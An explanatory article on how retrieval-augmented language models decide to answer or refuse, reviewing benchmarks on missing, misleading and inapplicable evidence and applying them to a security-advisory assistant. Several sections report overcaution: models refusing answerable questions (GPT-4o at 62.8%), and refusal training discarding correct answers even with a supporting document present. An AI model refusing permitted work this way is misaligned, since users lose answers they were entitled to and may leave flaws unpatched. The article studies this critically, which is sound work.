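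To make a misleading passage, a program found the correct answer in the text and replaced it with something of the same type. It moved years by 10, 20 or 30, changed other numbers by 10% to 30%, and swapped names for others of the same kind. In one passage, it changed the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from March 2017 to March 1997. The program replaced every mention and checked that the correct answer no longer appeared. The comparison of missing and misleading evidence uses only the 532 questions for which this worked.

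Setiawan read 200 of the altered passages and judged 13% of them broken, including one that named a brewery instead of the Dutch Empire as Indonesia's opponent. Excluding the broken passages made the models slightly more likely to answer, so clumsy edits don't explain the results.

### Five ways to get a refusal

Setiawan compared five methods:

1. **No instruction:** the prompt tells the model to use only the passages.
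2. **Refusal instruction:** the prompt adds that the model should abstain if the passages do not contain enough information.
3. **Reasoning first:** the model considers step by step whether the passages are sufficient, then decides.
4. **Memory comparison:** the model also answers without passages. If it is at least 50% confident in that answer and the two answers differ, the system refuses.
5. **Contradiction check:** this works like the memory comparison, except that a small classifier checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

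These are the average shares of questions answered:

| Method | Good evidence | Missing evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 91.7% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Refusal instruction | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasoning first | 78.5% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Memory comparison | 33.4% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Contradiction check | 54.7% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

With the refusal instruction, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions when the evidence was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Reasoning before answering helped little.

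The reply format may partly explain the very low rates for missing evidence. Every prompt, even the one with no refusal instruction, required the model to choose between "answer" and "abstain". Moon's experiment also found that simply giving models the option to refuse makes them refuse much more often.

Under the refusal instruction, the models judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a fluent false passage does. Such a passage would also count as sufficient under the definition in *Sufficient Context*, which allows the text to be wrong. Without documents, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no way to spot the error. The result reflects the limits of sufficiency checks more than these models' judgement.

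With the refusal instruction, the models answered about 63% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name more often disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question. A simpler explanation is that many of the refusals may be responses to a missing fact rather than to the false one, because HotpotQA questions draw on two supporting passages and the misleading condition supplies only one, in altered form.

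The two methods that use memory caught many more of the errors, but they also refused many questions needlessly. The memory comparison refused about half of the questions that the models had answered correctly from good evidence, and the contradiction check refused 31%. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tests and does not recommend using them.

Memory comparisons would be even less useful for new vulnerabilities. On HotpotQA, Phi-4 mini declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, which left nothing to compare, and the memory comparison lowered its answer rate on misleading evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model asked about last week's CVE would also have no remembered answer to compare. If a model confidently misremembers an older CVE, the check will reject the correct advisory.

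### True text that does not apply

A true passage can also mislead. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. Some questions came with a true statement that did not apply, and others with a false one that applied. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer in 29% of cases with the true statement and 75% with the false one. With the true statement, they kept the right answer in 57% of cases and abstained in 12%.

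One model, OLMo 2 13B, accounts for much of the 29%. It switched in 73% of cases, while the other five averaged 21%. It also switched in 62% of the cases where it had judged, when asked separately, that the statement did not apply. As with Self-RAG's labels, a correct assessment did not reliably change the answer.

The models in this test already knew the right answer, but they rarely know which version fixes a new CVE. With a new CVE, an advisory that doesn't apply could well mislead them more often than it did here.

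Misleading text can still affect newer models. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55% for resisting it, the best result among the frontier models tested, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14%. However, in an experiment with Qwen3 models, the effect came mainly from worked examples in the prompt, which an advisory search would not normally return. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would handle a misleading advisory.

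### 176 ways to spoil the evidence

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested a wider range of defects. They started with questions that leading models could answer, then had four language models alter the question or the passages using 176 specific techniques. The techniques cover six kinds of defect, shown here with invented advisory examples:

| Defect | Advisory example |
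|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The user asks about "the parser flaw", and the text describes two |
| Contradiction | The summary gives 2.4.2 as the fixed version, and the table gives 2.4.3 |
| Missing information | The advisory names no fixed version |
| False premise | The user asks about the Windows edition of a Linux-only product |
| Wrong level of detail | The user asks for the average severity of a vendor's flaws, and the text covers two of fifty |
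| Not a factual question | The user asks whether the library is worth keeping |

Each defect had three levels of severity. The mildest left the question answerable, so a refusal was an error, while the other two required a refusal. All four models had to approve an altered case before it entered the test. A human expert then checked 180 cases from each of the two resulting sets and approved 93% and 88% of them, respectively.

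The researchers tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier. The prompt listed a code for each reason to refuse, and a refusal counted as correct only if the model chose the right code. With a single passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, got 73.0% of the required refusals right. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4 got 36.1% right, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score at 47.4%.

These scores are low partly because models have difficulty naming the reason for a refusal. With a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason for 54.1% of its correct refusals. Models often chose "missing information" when the defect was something else. The reason matters because users who learn that an advisory contradicts itself can ask the vendor, but if they are told that it gives no fixed version, they may conclude that no fix exists.

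GPT-4o's caution also led it to refuse 62.8% of the answerable questions. OpenAI's o4-mini refused only 17.8% of them but answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation of −0.78). Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

The 62.8% is not the rate to expect for ordinary questions, because each of these questions contained a mild defect that a competent reader could resolve, and the prompt described seven kinds of refusal in detail, which probably encouraged refusing. But all the leading models had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, so the small changes or the prompt caused the refusals. Real advisories often contain similar small flaws, such as a product name spelled two ways.

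### Why another test found 99%

Brehme and Jatowt (2026) reported much better results in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*. TRIAD generates test questions from a RAG system's own documents. To make a question unanswerable, it replaces the retrieved text with passages that a language model has judged irrelevant. Given five such passages per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B identified the evidence as insufficient more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 nano did so about 94% of the time.

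The kind of defect explains most of the gap. TRIAD's test used plainly missing evidence, which was also the easiest defect in *RefusalBench*. Models correctly identified it there in 76% to 98% of single-passage cases, but no model correctly identified more than 31.1% of the cases with the wrong level of detail. Setiawan's small models also refused nearly every question when the evidence was missing, so the results of all three tests are consistent for missing evidence.

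The scoring also differed. Brehme and Jatowt accepted any statement that the context was insufficient, while Muhamed and colleagues required the right reason as well. TRIAD's test had no answerable questions, so it could not measure needless refusals.

Missing evidence can be harder to notice when related passages remain. In Foo and colleagues' test, the remaining passages covered the same government policies and could easily suggest an answer, and GPT-4o refused at most 61% of the questions. TRIAD, by contrast, had screened out anything relevant. An advisory search is more like Foo and colleagues' test, because an assistant that lacks one Electron advisory will probably retrieve several others, so I would not expect a 99% refusal rate there.

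### When irrelevant documents cause refusals

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied refusals they considered needless. They first sampled each model's answers without documents to find the questions it usually got right. Then they added ten documents and counted how often the model refused those questions.

Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of these questions when it was given no documents, but refused 35.5% of them when all ten documents it was given were irrelevant. The researchers call this "over-refusal", but most of these refusals would be right for an advisory assistant, because the documents did not support an answer.

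They also trained the model to refuse, using two methods:

- **R-tuning** finds questions that the model gets wrong without documents and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them.
- **In-context fine-tuning**, in the version that teaches refusal, adds irrelevant documents to each training question. The target is the correct answer if the model already knew it, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The published figures imply these results per 100 questions, with rounding:

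| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten irrelevant | None | 11 | 53 | 36 |
| Ten irrelevant | R-tuning | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Ten irrelevant | In-context | 33 | 24 | 42 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | None | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | R-tuning | 79 | 14 | 7 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | In-context | 64 | 13 | 23 |

Zhou, Huang and colleagues favour in-context fine-tuning when all the documents are irrelevant, because the model recovers many answers from memory. An advisory assistant should instead refuse when no document supports an answer, and R-tuning produced more refusals in that case (72 against 42). R-tuning also produced fewer false refusals when one document did support an answer (7 against 23). These results come from one small model and one set of questions, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

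When a supporting document was present, both kinds of training did more harm than good. In-context fine-tuning lost about 22 right answers and prevented only one wrong one. The researchers think this happens because the trained models refuse questions they can't answer from memory and neglect the document that contains the answer. This would be a serious fault in an advisory assistant, because its users mostly ask about facts that the model never learned.

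The training examples probably caused this fault, because neither method included a question that the model could answer only with a document. Other versions of in-context fine-tuning did include supporting documents, but when every target was a correct answer, the model never refused. Song and colleagues saw the same result when they removed the unanswerable questions from their training set.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes a more balanced approach, which trains a model on the same question with supporting, conflicting and unsupportive documents, so the right response depends on the evidence. Across four datasets and three model families, the trained models refused when retrieval missed the answer. They were about as accurate on supported questions as models trained only to answer. The method does not yet solve the problem of partly relevant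 evidence, the usual difficulty with advisories.

### An advisory for another version

Suppose a vendor maintains two release lines of a library, 2.x and 3.x, and one vulnerability affects both. The vendor publishes two nearly identical notices under the same CVE number. The first lists 2.4.3 as the fixed version, and the second lists 3.1.2. A user running version 3.1.0 asks which release fixes the flaw, and the search returns only the first notice.

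The notice passes the identifier check because its CVE number is right. It also names a fixed version, so a sufficiency judge that checks no further would accept it. The assistant then recommends 2.4.3, a version from an older release line that may not work with the user's software. The notice resembles the true but inapplicable statements in *MisleadQA* more than Setiawan's altered passages, because it states which versions it covers. A system can detect the mismatch by comparing those versions with the user's.

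*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested filtering by version on software documentation. One question asked how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript. An ordinary search also retrieved pages for versions 14 and 16, which described the function differently. On 20 questions about specific versions, ordinary RAG got 55% right. VersionRAG, which labels each passage with its version and searches only the requested one, got all 20 right, though this is a small sample.

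An advisory usually covers a range of versions, so the program has to check whether the user's version falls inside it. It should compare the numbers part by part, because 2.10 is later than 2.9 although it comes first alphabetically. If the user has 3.1.0 and the retrieved notice covers only 2.x, the assistant should say so and search for one that covers 3.x, not conclude that 3.1.0 is safe. If the user gives no version, the assistant can list the fixed version for each release line.

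This check fails if the notice is wrong, for example because someone typed 3.1.1 instead of 3.1.2. This is equivalent to Setiawan's altered passage, and nothing in the text reveals the error. The assistant would need a separate source, such as the vendor's release notes. The NVD would be a poor choice because it copies the CVE records and may repeat the mistake.

### The right advisory among nine others

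In the second example, the search returns ten advisories, one that answers the question and nine about different flaws in the same product. The nine irrelevant advisories need not cause a refusal. Without refusal training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered every question of this kind and got 86% right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of irrelevant documents from nine to 19 made little difference on short factual questions.

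Measures meant to prevent wrong answers, such as refusal training or a prompt with a long list of reasons to refuse, can cause needless refusals. Commercial products also refuse needlessly. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Users must then search by hand, and some will leave the security flaw unpatched.

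The identifier lookup avoids this problem when the question contains a CVE number. For other questions, a developer can at least measure the effect by asking each one twice, once with only the right advisory and once with nine others added. If the model consistently refuses more often in the second run, the added advisories must be the cause.

Sometimes the system is right to refuse even though the correct advisory is among the ten, because a careless split left the fixed version in a passage that the search did not retrieve. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) treats such incomplete passages as a separate reason to refuse, but only three of its 114 questions test it. When a passage is incomplete, the system should fetch the rest of the advisory before it refuses.
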